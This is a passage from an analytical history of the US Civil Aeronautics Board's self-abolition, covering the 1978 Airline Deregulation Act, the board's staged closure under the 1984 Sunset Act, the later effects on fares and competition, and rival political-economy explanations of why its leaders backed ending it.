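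Investors reacted quickly. Bailey reports that Flying Tiger's shares rose 47 per cent between October and December, from $11.13 to $16.38, while an index of transport shares rose 5.5 per cent. Federal Express began buying jets that could carry seven times as much as its largest existing plane. Freight service expanded sharply in the first year, most of all in cities that had lost their cargo flights under the board.

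Bailey says this made the passenger bill "a lot easier" to pass. The timing only partly supports her, because the Senate voted less than six months after the cargo law, before most of the first year's results were in. Cargo was also an easier case, because the companies most affected had asked for the change and no town would lose passenger flights. The early results mainly showed Congress that it could remove the board from part of the industry without the disruption opponents had predicted.

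### The last obstacles

Even in April 1978, more senators had doubts about the bill than the final vote suggests. The bill provided for automatic entry, which would let airlines add some routes without the board's usual approval. On the same day as the final vote, George McGovern of South Dakota proposed making this an experiment ending in June 1985. He lost by 72 votes to 21, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 756* (1978). At least twelve of the senators who supported him must therefore have voted for the bill anyway or not voted on it.

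After the House vote in September, the two chambers still had to agree on a single text. Cannon and Harold "Bizz" Johnson, who chaired the House transportation committee, would not start negotiations until Carter promised to sign a separate bill to help airports and airlines deal with aircraft noise. In *Airline deregulation and noise meeting*, Carter's aides Moore and Eizenstat (1978) reminded him that Johnson had promised in January to support deregulation with no such condition.

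Carter's budget office and economic advisers wanted him to refuse, because if airlines got new federal help to meet noise standards, other industries would ask for the same. Moore and Eizenstat recommended promising to sign an acceptable compromise if the chairmen finished the airline bill first, and Carter agreed. The noise bill failed that autumn because the House and Senate could not agree on it, though Carter signed another in 1980. The chairmen evidently believed that Carter wanted deregulation enough to make concessions for it, but they were no longer bargaining over whether to deregulate.

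Both chambers approved the final text in mid-October, the House by 356 to 6, according to Voteview. Carter signed it on 24 October 1978. (Bailey gives the 28th, but the printed law has the earlier date.)

### What each side got

The U.S. Congress' *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* (1978) was mostly tougher on the airlines and more generous to their employees than the bill Cannon's committee had approved a year earlier, so the negotiators did not simply meet halfway between competition and protection.

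| | Senate committee's bill, October 1977 | Final Act, October 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Fare cuts normally safe from the board's veto | Up to 35 per cent | Up to 50 per cent |
| Who had to prove their case in a dispute over a new route | The applicant | The opponent |
| New routes an airline could enter automatically | One a year, then two from 1981 | One a year, 1979 to 1981 |
| Routes it could close to automatic entry | Three a year at first, falling to one in 1983 | One a year, 1979 to 1981 |
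| Job cuts at an airline that could trigger aid | 15 per cent of employees | 7.5 per cent within a year |
| Longest period of aid | Three years | Six years |

An airline's bankruptcy could also trigger aid under either version. Carter had wanted to pay employees only when deregulation caused serious losses, and the Act required the board to find that deregulation was the major cause. Employees needed at least four years' service to qualify. Airlines that held certificates before the Act had to offer vacancies first to workers whom other regulated airlines laid off over the next ten years, though an airline could recall its own former staff before hiring them.

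Small towns got a ten-year guarantee of service. For most places outside Alaska, this meant at least two round trips a day, five days a week, or whatever they had in 1977 if that was less. If no airline would provide the flights without a subsidy, the government would pay one. An airline that wanted to leave had to give notice, and the board could make it stay until there was a replacement. The subsidy now depended on the town's needs rather than the airline's, and the public could see what it cost.

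The Act also benefited lenders. It extended federal guarantees, which could cover up to 90 per cent of a loan to buy aircraft, to commuter, charter and intrastate airlines. Adams had opposed the expansion. He argued that the guarantees had helped local airlines buy larger planes, which made them want to stop serving small towns.

The board's powers would end in stages. Its control over domestic passenger routes would expire at the end of 1981, except for the small-town guarantee. Its control over domestic passenger fares would expire on 1 January 1983, when the Justice Department would also gain authority over domestic airline mergers. The part of the law that established the board would expire on 1 January 1985, and its remaining duties would go to other departments. This schedule gave opponents several years to adjust, and supporters would not need another vote for the board to end.

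### Where the sunset came from

Ford's bill did not set a date for closing the board. Ascik went through the Senate committee's bill provision by provision in January 1978 and mentioned no plan to close it. Adams discussed the House's draft in detail that March and did not mention one either. Neither man is likely to have overlooked the abolition of a federal agency, so the clause was probably added between March and October. It most likely came from the House, where Kahn testified about the board's future that year.

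The idea of a sunset law, under which an agency would have to justify its existence by a fixed date or close automatically, was already popular in Congress. Members had introduced more than fifty bills on sunset reviews and zero-based budgeting in two years, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Sunset Proposals*. Zero-based budgeting makes an agency justify all its spending, not just the increase over last year. Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine led the campaign to apply such reviews to the whole government. The Senate passed his bill at the end of the same Congress, he says in the Congressional Record's *Sunset Act of 1979* (1979).

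The CAB clause appears to draw on these proposals. It required the board to review each of its programmes, identify others that did the same work, and consider what it could achieve with less money, the same amount or more. Few of these requirements were specific to airlines.

Borrowing the form of a sunset law made abolition easier to vote for. Members of Congress did not have to be certain in 1978 that the country could manage without the board, because the board would first report on the results and Congress could still extend it. But the board would close if Congress did nothing, so people who wanted to keep it would have to pass a new law, which is usually much harder than blocking one.

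The board's leaders probably did not invent this arrangement, since the board had at first resisted its closure. But by September 1978 both Kahn and Cohen had said they were willing to see the board end. Their support must have made the clause easier to pass, since nervous members would have had a good reason to remove it if the expert agency had warned against it.

The Act also directed the board to tell Congress by 1 January 1984 whether the public interest required it to continue and, if it thought so, to recommend changes to the law. By then Kahn and Cohen had left, and Dan McKinnon was chairman.

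## How was the board closed, what survived it, and why did it not return?

The day after he signed the Airline Deregulation Act, President Carter wrote to the board's members and staff that an agency abolishing itself once it had become unnecessary would be an event of "historic significance". He also wrote, "I do not at all contemplate the disappearance of your jobs". The government would still need experienced people to handle international aviation, enforce antitrust rules, protect passengers and subsidise flights to small towns.

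Carter was promising to abolish the agency and keep its employees. The U.S. Congress had scheduled the abolition in stages, ending the board's control of domestic routes on 31 December 1981, its control of domestic fares on 1 January 1983 and the board itself on 1 January 1985. Congress had also assigned some of the remaining work to other departments but had not mentioned most of the rules that protected passengers.

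### Planning for the end

On 29 October 1979, a year after the Act, the board set up six task forces to plan its closure. GAO's *The Civil Aeronautics Board Should Expand Its Sunset Planning* (1980), a letter to Chairman Cohen, describes their work. Five dealt with functions that would move to other agencies: international aviation, the small-town subsidy, mergers and antitrust, information services, and consumer protection. They had to work out how many staff each function needed and get the receiving agency to agree to take those staff. The sixth dealt with routes and fares and had to list the positions that would disappear.

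GAO thought the task forces were concentrating too much on personnel. The leader of the consumer group said his team was identifying the staff who worked on consumer protection, but not which laws had to move or which agency should enforce them. Officials who look after their colleagues first are acting much as theories of bureaucracy predict, but here their self-interest probably made the closure easier, because a lawyer with a job waiting at the Transportation Department had less reason to fight for the board's survival.

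The rule on overbooked flights shows what the planners could miss. Airlines sell more tickets than seats because some passengers never turn up, so occasionally a flight has too many passengers. Each airline had to file a tariff, a list of its fares and conditions, and the board made it state there how it would choose whom to leave behind and what it would pay them. But the board's power to demand tariffs would expire at the start of 1983. Unless the board rewrote the rule as an ordinary regulation, passengers left behind would lose their guaranteed compensation two years before the board closed.

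The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was the obvious agency to take over consumer protection, but the law barred it from regulating airlines. The board also had duties few people would consider aviation policy, such as controlling the credit that airlines gave to political candidates. GAO advised the board to review every law it administered and send Congress a proposal as soon as possible.

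### An attempt to close sooner

The Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, did not want to wait until 1985 to close the board. The Christian Science Monitor's *Congress shows no signs of wanting to rescue the no-smoking section* (1981) reported in March that the board might close as early as autumn 1982.

The board did not resist being closed, and sent Congress its own proposal on 7 May 1981, as Eschwege, a GAO director, testified in *The Changing Airline Industry* (1981). The board and the Transportation Department each had a bill introduced that year to close the board before 1985, according to GAO's *Legislation Needed To Clarify Future Of Consumer Protection And Federal Preemption* (1984). The bills would also have let the FTC police unfair practices by airlines.

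The U.S. Senate's *Early sunset of the Civil Aeronautics Board* (1981) records three days of hearings in July on closing the board early. In December, GAO's *Comments on H.R. 5103, Snyder letter* (1981) raised no objection to a House bill to transfer the board's functions. Congress enacted none of these proposals.

The board's leaders could have done nothing and kept their agency until 1985, so their request to close early is good evidence that they meant what they had said about abolition. But they were giving up less than when they supported abolition in 1978. The board was about to lose its control of routes and, a year later, of fares, so closing early would have cut short only its last years, when its main job was gone.

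Congress instead let the board keep one of its powers for longer. The Justice Department was due to take over responsibility for domestic airline mergers in January 1983. According to Reagan's signing statement (Reagan Library, 1982), a bill he signed in October 1982 left that responsibility with the board until 1985, though the bill was mostly about insurance for flights that served military or foreign policy interests.

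The board also continued to write new rules. It proposed one against bias in the computer systems that travel agents used to book flights, and another to make airlines publish realistic schedules. It stopped new airlines from selling tickets before it had approved them to fly. The board thought such checks mattered more now that almost anyone could start an airline, because an unstable company might take passengers' money and fail. These rules added to what the board's successor would inherit, but they were compatible with deregulation because they left airlines free to choose their routes and fares.

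### Rules with no owner

On 31 January 1984, a month late, the Civil Aeronautics Board submitted the review that Congress had demanded in 1978, *Implementation of the provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* (1984), which ran to more than 200 pages. Soon afterwards, the board testified in favour of giving the Transportation Department authority over all air transport.

Less than a year before the board was due to close, the agencies still disagreed about what would happen to the consumer rules. The Transportation Department thought the FTC could take over most of this work without a new law, because the bar on the FTC regulating airlines would lapse when the board closed. The FTC thought the bar would remain, and GAO agreed.

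GAO found that the ban on unfair and deceptive practices would lapse when the board closed, because the ban depended on the board's existence. The requirement that airlines provide safe and adequate service did not depend on the board and would remain law, but no federal agency could enforce it. Courts might then let passengers sue airlines directly under that requirement, which Congress did not appear to have intended.

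A similar problem arose with federal pre-emption, under which a federal law can prevent states from making their own rules on the same subject. In 1978 Congress had barred states from regulating the services of airlines operating under a particular part of federal aviation law. Most of that part would expire with the board, and it was unclear whether the bar would survive. If it did not, an airline flying to twenty states might face twenty sets of rules on lost baggage. The Air Transport Association told GAO that it feared overlapping state regulation and taxes.

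Some of the consumer rules may not have been needed. From 1981 to 1983 the board exempted one new airline, which mainly flew business travellers on short routes, from its rules on baggage and overbooking. The airline still gave passengers some protection in both areas, and its complaint rate fell and was comparable to the industry average. But the board meanwhile closed its field offices and began sending complaints directly to airlines, so it would have recorded fewer complaints anyway.

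One airline is weak evidence, and this one was trying to attract business travellers, who fly often and can switch to another airline. Consumer groups pointed out that airlines are unlikely to advertise how well they pay for lost bags, so passengers have trouble comparing them. None of the agencies had properly studied which rules were still necessary. GAO therefore recommended moving all the rules to the Transportation Department, which could repeal the unnecessary ones later.

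### What Congress ended and what it moved

Congress mostly followed this advice in the *Civil Aeronautics Board Sunset Act of 1984*, which became law on 4 October, less than three months before the board closed.

| Function | Plan in 1978 | Outcome under the 1984 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic passenger routes | End in 1981 | Already ended |
| Domestic passenger fares | End in 1983 | Already ended |
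| Airline mergers | Justice Department | Transportation Department until 1989, then no special airline authority |
| Agreements between airlines, and their antitrust immunity | Justice Department | Transportation Department, with authority over domestic agreements ending in 1989 |
| International routes | Transportation Department, consulting the State Department | Same |
| Small-town subsidy | Transportation Department | Same |
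| Domestic mail rates | Postal Service | Same, except within Alaska until 1989 |
| Consumer protection | Mostly unassigned | Transportation Department |

Congress gave the Transportation Department every board power that it had neither ended nor assigned elsewhere. Rules and licences connected with the transferred functions stayed in force until someone with the authority changed them. The House version of the bill preserved federal pre-emption, according to GAO, but did not settle how far it reached. The department also inherited the board's duties under the Animal Welfare Act.

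If a function went to another agency, the people who performed it went too, along with their files, contracts and unspent money. The president's budget director would settle any disputes. Congress also arranged for the board's performance reviews to count towards merit pay in the new jobs. But it made no such provision for people whose function had ended. Carter's assurance was therefore much more reliable for a specialist in international routes than for someone who worked on domestic fares.

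The closure abolished the board's main powers. After 1981, no federal official could keep an airline off a route such as Chicago to Denver on the grounds that another airline already flew it. The five-member commission also ceased to exist, and Congress removed its chairman and members from the government's pay schedule.

Much of the board's other work continued elsewhere. In March 1985 the Transportation Department published complaint figures that the board had collected, which showed that passengers filed 10,332 complaints in 1984, the board's last year, up from 9,066 in 1983 (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Airline Consumer Complaint Report Shows 14% Increase in 1984*, 1985). The board's work on airline statistics also survived. It went to one office of the department and later to another, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, according to a notice from the U.S. Department of Transportation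 (1995).

Moving a power could still change how the government used it. The Transportation Department approved every airline merger it reviewed while it had authority over them, even when the Justice Department objected, according to the former deregulator writing in The American Prospect. One of the mergers joined Northwest and Republic, which competed at both of their main hubs, Minneapolis and Detroit. The writer thought a stricter policy might have preserved more competition, but admitted that the industry could have become concentrated anyway. If the original plan had survived, the Justice Department would have decided these cases. Congress probably did the most damage in the closure by moving this power to the wrong department, rather than by ending any other power.

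### The subsidy that outlived its deadline

The small-town subsidy, now called Essential Air Service, was due to end in October 1988 along with the ten-year guarantee of flights. Until then, an airline could take over a subsidised route after two years if it offered much better service for the same money, or the same essential service for much less. Congress required officials to give "great weight" to the town's opinion of the change.

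Members of Congress soon began to protect particular places. In the 1984 Act, they named five towns in Alaska, including Cordova and Wrangell, and generally barred smaller aircraft from the towns' guaranteed flights until 1987. They limited the subsidy for the five towns to about $3.6 million a year.

Congress renewed the national programme for ten years in 1987 and removed the end date in 1996. In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting $308 million from it in the 2026 budget. That October a government shutdown threatened to interrupt the payments, but the Transportation Department found money to keep the flights going. The programme was still operating in 2026, almost forty years after it was due to end.

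Congress had set end dates for both the board and the subsidy in the same law, but the subsidy continued past its date while the board closed on schedule. The subsidy had much more reliable defenders. People in each town knew which flights they would lose and could call their members of Congress. By 1985, the board could no longer give most airlines the protection that had made it valuable to them.

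### Did the results justify closing the board?

The first results were mixed. Eschwege gave Congress these average yearly increases:

| | 1970–1977 | 1978–1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Air fares per passenger-mile | 5.2 per cent | 11.0 per cent |
| Prices that airlines paid for fuel, labour and other costs | 10.1 per cent | 16.9 per cent |
| Consumer prices | 6.6 per cent | 10.8 per cent |

After 1978, fares rose about six percentage points a year more slowly than airlines' costs, compared with five before, so the early improvement was small. A defender of the board could point out that fares had risen more slowly than consumer prices before 1978 and slightly faster afterwards, but airlines' costs also rose exceptionally fast in those later years. In 1980 a recession and expensive fuel hit the industry. Fares rose by 29 per cent that year, and the load factor fell from 63 to 58 per cent.

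Small towns did better than many had feared. In the ten years before the Act, 137 communities lost all service from certificated airlines. By the end of 1980, only two communities had lost it under the new law, temporarily and with their consent. Between October 1977 and October 1980, weekly departures from the smallest places rose by about 1 per cent, but the number of seats fell by 11 per cent because the average departing plane shrank from about 37 seats to 32. Flights between small communities also declined markedly.

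The longer-term record is much more favourable. Borenstein and Rose estimated that fares in 2005 were about 30 per cent lower than they would have been under the board's old formula, updated for costs, and that travellers gained about $28 billion that year as a result.

Fuller planes can explain most of a reduction that size. The updated formula follows the cost of flying a seat, full or empty, and the board had assumed that airlines would fill 55 per cent of their seats. If fares are 30 per cent lower and a seat costs the same to fly, an airline has to fill about 79 per cent of its seats to break even (55 ÷ 0.7). By 2005 US airlines were filling more than three-quarters of them. PSA's passengers in California had also accepted fuller planes in return for lower fares.

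The $28 billion figure depends on what the board would otherwise have done. Kahn's board was already allowing large discounts in 1978, and a surviving board might have kept doing so. The estimate is therefore better evidence against the old system of regulation than against every form of the board. The gains were also unequal, since people who had to travel at short notice often paid much more than holidaymakers.

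The airlines themselves fared much worse. By 1984, 47 new airlines had entered the industry, and over the next three years 48 left it through liquidation or acquisition, according to Rose's *After Airline Deregulation and Alfred E. Kahn* (2012). Industry-wide losses became more common than under the board. Before 1978, Kahn had worried that free competition might be destructive. Rose thinks that fear was probably misplaced, because airlines could still raise money for new investment.

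Competition from new low-cost airlines put pressure on jobs and wages at the established airlines, whose costs were persistently higher. This was, as Kahn said, "competition doing exactly what we hoped and expected it to do", but some workers lost their jobs. The 1978 Act offered aid to displaced workers, though Congress had to appropriate the money separately, and either chamber could block the Labor Department's rules for paying it.

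Concentration was a more serious problem for the reformers because they had promised competition. Large airlines came to dominate many hubs, and Kahn blamed the government for failing to stop mergers, expand airports and charge airlines more to use them at busy times. Low-cost airlines later restored some competition, and by 2010 more than 60 per cent of US passengers travelled on routes where at least one of them flew. These airlines have struggled since then, and Spirit, one of the best known, filed for bankruptcy in November 2024 and again in August 2025.

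Some critics, including the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman in a 2023 book, want to restore some public control over airlines' routes and prices. The former deregulator who wrote in The American Prospect had seen his own airline fail, but he still preferred to have the government protect competition rather than set fares. The evidence fits his position better than Sitaraman's. Dominant hubs and scarce airport space are real problems, but the old board also kept competitors out, and fares were higher under it.

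### Why the airlines did not get their protection back

Congress never restored control of fares and routes, even though the airlines had more reason than the critics to want the board back and much more money to spend on lobbying. Under Stigler's theory, an organised industry that is losing money to competition will ask the government for protection and usually get it. Twenty-five years of competition had hurt the airlines, their unions and their suppliers, while the passengers who benefited were not organised.

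Levine (2006), in *Why Weren't the Airlines Reregulated?*, argues that after deregulation the airlines were no longer united enough to overturn a popular law. The board had made them alike. They charged the same fares on a route and could not choose their own networks, so they tended to want the same things from Washington. Once they were free to choose, they adopted different strategies, some of which succeeded at the expense of others.

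Such a campaign would have broken down because almost any rule strict enough to protect one airline would have harmed another that could afford its own lobbyists. A minimum fare would have helped an airline with high costs, but it would have taken away the low fares that were the main attraction of a rival such as Southwest. A ban on new competitors would have protected an airline at its own hub but stopped it from expanding into other airlines' hubs.

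Levine slightly overstates the contrast between the two periods. United broke with the other airlines by endorsing deregulation before the 1978 Act, while the board still controlled its routes and fares, so regulation had not made the companies' interests identical. The way Congress closed the board probably also helped keep the old system from returning. If the board had survived with weaker rules, airlines that wanted the old system back might have lobbied for friendlier board members. With the board gone, they would have had to persuade Congress to pass a law creating a new regulator.

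The industry's success in getting other kinds of help supports Levine's explanation. Congress gave airlines cash and loan guarantees after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and tens of billions of dollars to keep paying their employees during the pandemic. The airlines clearly still had influence in Washington. But low-cost and hub airlines are unlikely to agree on a minimum fare, even though both can accept government money.

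## Which explanation of the board's self-abolition fits the evidence?

Scholars, including some who had worked at the board, were already debating why it was being abolished before it closed. Most tried to explain why Congress deregulated the airlines, which is a separate question from why the board's leaders helped. For example, if the airlines had little left to gain from regulation, that could explain why they lost the vote in Congress, but it wouldn't explain why the board's leaders wanted deregulation.

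Carter signed the Act more than two years before Ronald Reagan took office, so the popular explanation that credits Reagan and a national turn against government does not fit the dates. Reform had support from liberal Democrats as well as conservatives.

### An idea that was ready

The political scientists Derthick and Quirk (1985) asked in *The Politics of Deregulation* how deregulation could succeed when its benefits were spread thinly across the public and organised companies and unions opposed it. They found important similarities between airlines, trucking and telecommunications. Economists agreed almost unanimously that the regulation was wasteful, so its defenders had trouble finding independent experts to support them. Leaders in the White House and Congress wanted credit for reform, so each had a reason to go at least as far as the others. The agencies could also begin deregulating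 under existing law, without waiting for Congress.

The history of the airline bill fits this explanation well. Cannon followed Kennedy in taking up the subject, and the final Act was mostly tougher on the airlines than the bill from Cannon's committee. One would normally expect a bill that threatens an organised industry to get weaker on its way through Congress. The explanation also includes a motive for agency heads, since Robson and Kahn could build their reputations by reducing the board's power.

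Joskow, Noll and colleagues (1994), in *Economic Regulation*, point out that more than fifteen years passed between Caves's book and serious deregulation. If good evidence were enough, Congress should have acted in the 1960s. They discuss the garbage can model, which could account for the delay. In this model, officials who run a stable system seldom think about alternatives to it. When a shock arrives, they need a solution quickly, so they take one from whatever academics and think tanks have already produced.

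Altshuler's history in *The politics of deregulation* fits the model. In 1962 President Kennedy sent Congress a bill to increase competition in surface transport, and it never got out of committee in either house. Economists made the same argument for most of the next fifteen years, with little effect. But after the oil crisis of 1973, inflation became the country's main political worry, and most remedies for it were painful. Nobody thought regulatory reform would reduce inflation by much, but economists agreed that it would help a little and do no damage elsewhere.

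The garbage can model is also incomplete. It can explain why politicians adopted an idea years after it was proposed, but not why they chose that idea over others. Economists were also recommending freer markets in farming, energy and medical care, but Joskow and colleagues note that politicians seriously considered the advice only on economic regulation. Altshuler suggests that airlines were a convenient place to start. The industry was fairly small, had no important political base, and sold directly to the public, so voters knew its prices.

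### An honest mistake

Levine argued in 1981 that Congress had made a mistake in 1938 and corrected it in 1978. He used a working definition of regulation in the public interest: it should make the economy more efficient or move wealth towards people whom most of the public considers deserving, through a process that people accept as fair. Regulation that did neither might begin through error or misleading lobbying, but it should not last once people understood its effects.

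His version of 1938 is plausible. Many businesses had failed in the Depression, yet new companies kept trying to start airlines. Congress saw this as reckless optimism about a business that could not make money. Senator McCarran, who managed the bill, told the Senate that the new agency could let a second airline join United on the route between Chicago and Salt Lake City if there was enough traffic for both. He denied that the bill would freeze any airline's position. But in the same speech he said he wanted to give the pioneering airlines an advantage, so the record is consistent with Congress having made a mistake or having done those airlines a favour.

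Levine's stronger evidence is a list of six facts about deregulation that theories of capture and official self-interest do not explain.

| Levine's fact | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| Deregulation left the board and Congress with fewer favours to hand out | Well, although Congress kept the small-town subsidy and later protected particular towns |
| It reduced the board's size and power | Well for power. The staff was larger in 1980 (753) than in 1970 (686), according to Joskow and colleagues, and shrank later |
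| Its supporters aimed at efficiency and made only minor exceptions | Mostly, but the aid for workers and the wider loan guarantees were substantial exceptions |
| It appealed to a huge, unorganised group of travellers, many of whom seldom flew | Well |
| The industry fought it hard | Partly, because United supported it from 1975 and American later changed sides |
| The board came to promote deregulation and its own closure | Well for its leaders, though members differed about closure |

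Of these facts, the board's support for closure is the hardest for the older theories to explain. The kind of regulator Peltzman described might cut fares to please travellers, but it would keep the power to raise them again. Some theorists thought regulation survived because it gave lawyers work. Levine replied that this theory could explain the board's abolition only if the lawyers preferred one spectacular final battle to an endless supply of small ones.

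His own theory does not easily explain why Congress left other mistakes uncorrected. Crandall (1986), in *Economic Rents as a Barrier to Deregulation*, found equally good cases for reform in television broadcasting, merchant shipping and telephone service, but Congress had not deregulated any of them by law. If evidence of waste were enough, Congress should have deregulated some of those industries before airlines. Crandall doubted that economists' testimony had changed many minds in Congress. He thought Congress could take away the benefits of regulation only where they were small.

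### Was there much left to defend?

Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, reassessed the theory that he and Stigler had developed. The theory can explain the end of regulation if regulation stops producing gains for the groups it favours. Airline regulation had largely stopped doing so. The companies had spent much of the extra revenue it brought on half-empty flights and some of it on wages, so their owners had little left to protect.

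Crandall's comparison supports this. He estimated that airline owners stood to lose close to nothing from deregulation, and trucking owners perhaps $400 million. Congress passed laws deregulating both industries. It could not pass a bill for telephones, where regulated prices moved billions of dollars a year from some customers to others. Congress barely discussed reform in television, where the extra profits were worth more than the cost of replacing the whole industry's equipment.

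Airline employees, however, did have something to lose. In 1975 they earned an average of $7.22 an hour, 59 per cent more than private workers outside farming. By 1984 the gap had narrowed to 39 per cent. Much of the gap reflected the skills of pilots and mechanics. But if regulation had raised wages by 10 to 15 per cent, as later studies mostly suggest, it was worth very roughly $430 million to $610 million a year to the industry's 326,000 workers, assuming they worked full-time. That is at least as much as the trucking owners had at stake. Crandall attributes the workers' defeat to the general decline of unions. The unionized share of private workers had been falling since the mid-1950s, and many unions were occupied with industries damaged by imports.

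The timing is harder to explain. Airlines had made high profits only in the mid-1950s and mid-1960s, so they had also had little to defend in earlier periods, yet nobody closed the board then. Most of the trunk carriers also fought for the board in 1975, even though their profits were poor. They may have expected to do even worse without it, as several of them did after 1978.

McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* explains the timing better. It uses a model by the political scientist Barry Weingast in which members of Congress leave an agency alone as long as the voters and companies that matter to them are content. Such an agency looks captured because nobody is checking on it. By the early 1970s, recession, higher fuel prices and empty seats had pushed airline returns below the board's target. The board responded by protecting the airlines further. It imposed the route moratorium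 and encouraged airlines to agree among themselves to run fewer flights. This was so plainly bad for travellers that it became a political problem, and Congress investigated.

McDonnell asks whether economists or economics caused deregulation, and concludes that both mattered. His account explains why the board's most protective years came just before its reform. It also suggests that the board, having done badly at a Senate hearing, may have supported reform to survive. The dates fit, since Robson testified in favor of weakening the board's powers about a year after Kennedy's hearings. But an agency cannot save itself by closing, so this motive explains Robson's position much better than Kahn's.

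Economic pressure also mattered because it affected airlines differently. In *Deregulation* (1990), Kahn wrote that the reform "owed a great deal" to United's unhappiness with the board. An economist of his reputation had good reason to credit economics, so his acknowledgment of one company's self-interest deserves some weight.

### Someone to act for the passengers

The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by who gains and who loses from them. Bailey applies Wilson's categories to the two airline laws. The cargo airlines were few and organised, so they could lobby for reform themselves. In passenger service, millions of travellers would each gain a little, while a few airlines and their unions would lose a lot. Such reform needs what Wilson called a political entrepreneur, someone who takes up the cause of people too scattered to organise.

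Weiser's *Alfred Kahn as a Case Study of a Political Entrepreneur* (2008) gives this role to Kahn. *Ideas and Political Entrepreneurs*, a 2012 Marginal Revolution blog post, gives it to both Kennedy and Kahn.

Kennedy fits the description better, because he made air fares a public issue without having any authority over airline law. According to Joskow and colleagues, a congressional committee can usually block changes in its own field, but it may produce a bill it would not otherwise have wanted if someone threatens to bypass it. Cannon's decision to hold hearings a year after Kennedy's looks like an example.

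Kahn arrived after the board had changed direction. The blog post credits him with allowing Super Saver fares, but those began under Robson, whom the post never mentions. Kahn accepted the title of political entrepreneur only if it was qualified as "unwitting". But once he believed in the reform, he was very good at winning support for it. Altshuler writes that he quickly became the most popular bureaucrat in Washington.

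The entrepreneurship theory predicts very little about which policies will fall because, as Joskow and colleagues observe, a skilful politician could in principle assemble a majority against almost any policy. They would expect such a campaign to succeed only when the public was very unhappy, but Derthick and Quirk, in a passage that McDonnell quotes, say that airline regulation was not strictly a mass issue. The theory describes what Kennedy did, but inflation and the board's own behaviour do more to explain why his campaign succeeded when it did.

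### Did Kahn's team have anything to lose?

None of these explanations fully accounts for the officials who supported closing their own agency. They may simply have had nothing to lose. Kahn had tenure at Cornell, and Levine and Gaskins had also come from universities. If only professors with other jobs waiting would do this, we could learn little about ordinary officials from the case.

Levine raised this objection himself. He conceded that Kahn and his chief aides had relatively little to lose. But he pointed out that Robson and Cohen were lawyers without tenure, that other board members also supported deregulation, and that the career staff were sceptical at first but came to support it. He added that the theories of regulation gave almost no weight to who ran an agency and had never contained an exception for professors. He thought the theories could not be very robust if a whole agency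 could be untypical for four years.

The best evidence for his reply predates Kahn's arrival at the board. In 1976, according to Joskow and colleagues, Robson told the Senate that the board unanimously supported substantially reducing its control over fares and entry. At the time, Kahn was regulating utilities in New York and Bailey was at Bell Laboratories. Tenure therefore cannot explain why the board agreed to give up much of its power.

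Tenure might still help to explain abolition, which had fewer supporters. Kahn, who had tenure, volunteered his support. Of the two nominees without tenure, Schaffer would not commit herself, and Cohen endorsed abolition when that was the convenient answer. Three people are far too few to establish a pattern, but their cases do not rule out the objection.

Levine's claim about the career staff is the weakest part of his reply, because he gives no survey or count. He had also been one of their bosses, and people who disagree with a boss's favourite policy often keep quiet. Pulsifer's report shows that some career officials wanted reform two years before Kahn arrived, but only four of its authors came from the staff of an agency of roughly 700 people.

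Levine was also describing his own conduct when he said that he and his colleagues acted for the public, which is a reason for caution. But his later view meant admitting that he had been wrong to predict in 1976 that regulators would cling to their jobs.

The dispute over tenure matters less because the board's closing date was so late. Members served six-year terms, and the Act kept the board open for slightly longer than that, so every member then in office could finish a full term and gave up only the chance of reappointment. The lawyers on the board therefore had little more to lose than the professors did. Carter had also told the staff that he did not expect their jobs to disappear. The members' support for abolition is therefore weak evidence that officials will make large personal sacrifices.

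### What would have happened otherwise?

Without Kahn, Congress would probably still have passed a reform law, because the Senate committee approved its bill by a wide margin when he had been at the board for only about four months. But that bill was milder than the final Act and apparently set no date for closing the board. Kahn's orders and testimony came between the two and probably account for some of the difference.

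The board needed willing leaders, but they did not have to be Robson and Kahn. A chairman like Timm, who wanted to keep the old system, could have done more harm to reform by blocking discounts and warning Congress that small towns would lose their flights. But Carter could soon have replaced him as chairman. In trucking, the Interstate Commerce Commission clung to detailed regulation until Carter's appointees took over and changed its policy.

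Leadership probably mattered most to the closure itself. If the chairman had testified in 1978 that the country still needed a small board, Congress could easily have dropped the sunset clause and kept the rest of the Act. Travellers would have had the same cheap fares and little reason to object. So abolition required the leaders at least to accept it. Their active support made it easier, but Congress might have abolished the board without that support.

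Without PSA's fares in California and Southwest's in Texas, reformers would have been asking Congress to trust a theory. Levine thought these fares were probably indispensable for persuading sceptics, because passengers could see the frequent flights that regulation gave them but not the cheap ones it prevented. He had published the first of these comparisons himself and may have overrated their importance. But the airlines' trade group tried to explain the difference in fares and mostly failed, which supports his view. Congress might have loosened some rules without this evidence, as a gesture against inflation, but it is much less likely to have closed the board.

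The evidence alone was not enough to produce reform, as the long delay before 1975 showed. Reform also needed a majority in Congress, because only Congress could abolish the board. Without that majority, Kahn's orders would have been easy to reverse.

The coalition was broader than it had to be. It ranged from the American Conservative Union to Common Cause, a group that campaigns for accountable government. According to Altshuler, consumer groups, which had spent the 1960s working with unions for more regulation, now had to ally with business. The House passed its bill almost unanimously, so the reformers could have lost several of these allies and still won easily. They needed Cannon more, because his subcommittee could have stopped the bill.

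A law as drastic as the 1978 Act probably required an industry that had little to protect or could not agree on what to protect, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that Congress needed a working example of cheaper flights. Crandall's comparison suggests that a richer and more united industry could have blocked the law, and so does Kahn's remark about United. But Crandall looked at only a few industries, and they differed in other ways. For instance, voters as well as companies defended cheap rural telephone service.

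Other conditions mainly affected the timing. Inflation gave politicians a reason to act in the 1970s. Altshuler also points to some luck, because an economic upturn let airlines cut fares and raise profits at the same time. Recession and expensive fuel had ended that by 1980, and the airline bill would have been harder to pass then. Congress might still have passed it, since it deregulated trucking that year. The cargo law and Kahn's discounts also seem to have sped up the vote.

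One case cannot show how much each condition contributed, because the conditions all arose within a few years and strengthened one another. Kennedy's hearings relied on the economists' evidence, and Kahn's orders reduced the airlines' reasons to oppose a law.

It also cannot show that the same conditions would close another agency. Joskow and colleagues list ten industries in which economic regulation changed substantially after 1975, and only the airlines' regulator had closed by the time they wrote. Economists had reached the same consensus about trucking, President Carter had appointed reformers to its regulator too, and Congress passed a trucking law less than two years after the airline law. But that regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, still had 661 employees in 1990.

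## Have the leaders of other agencies tried to end them?

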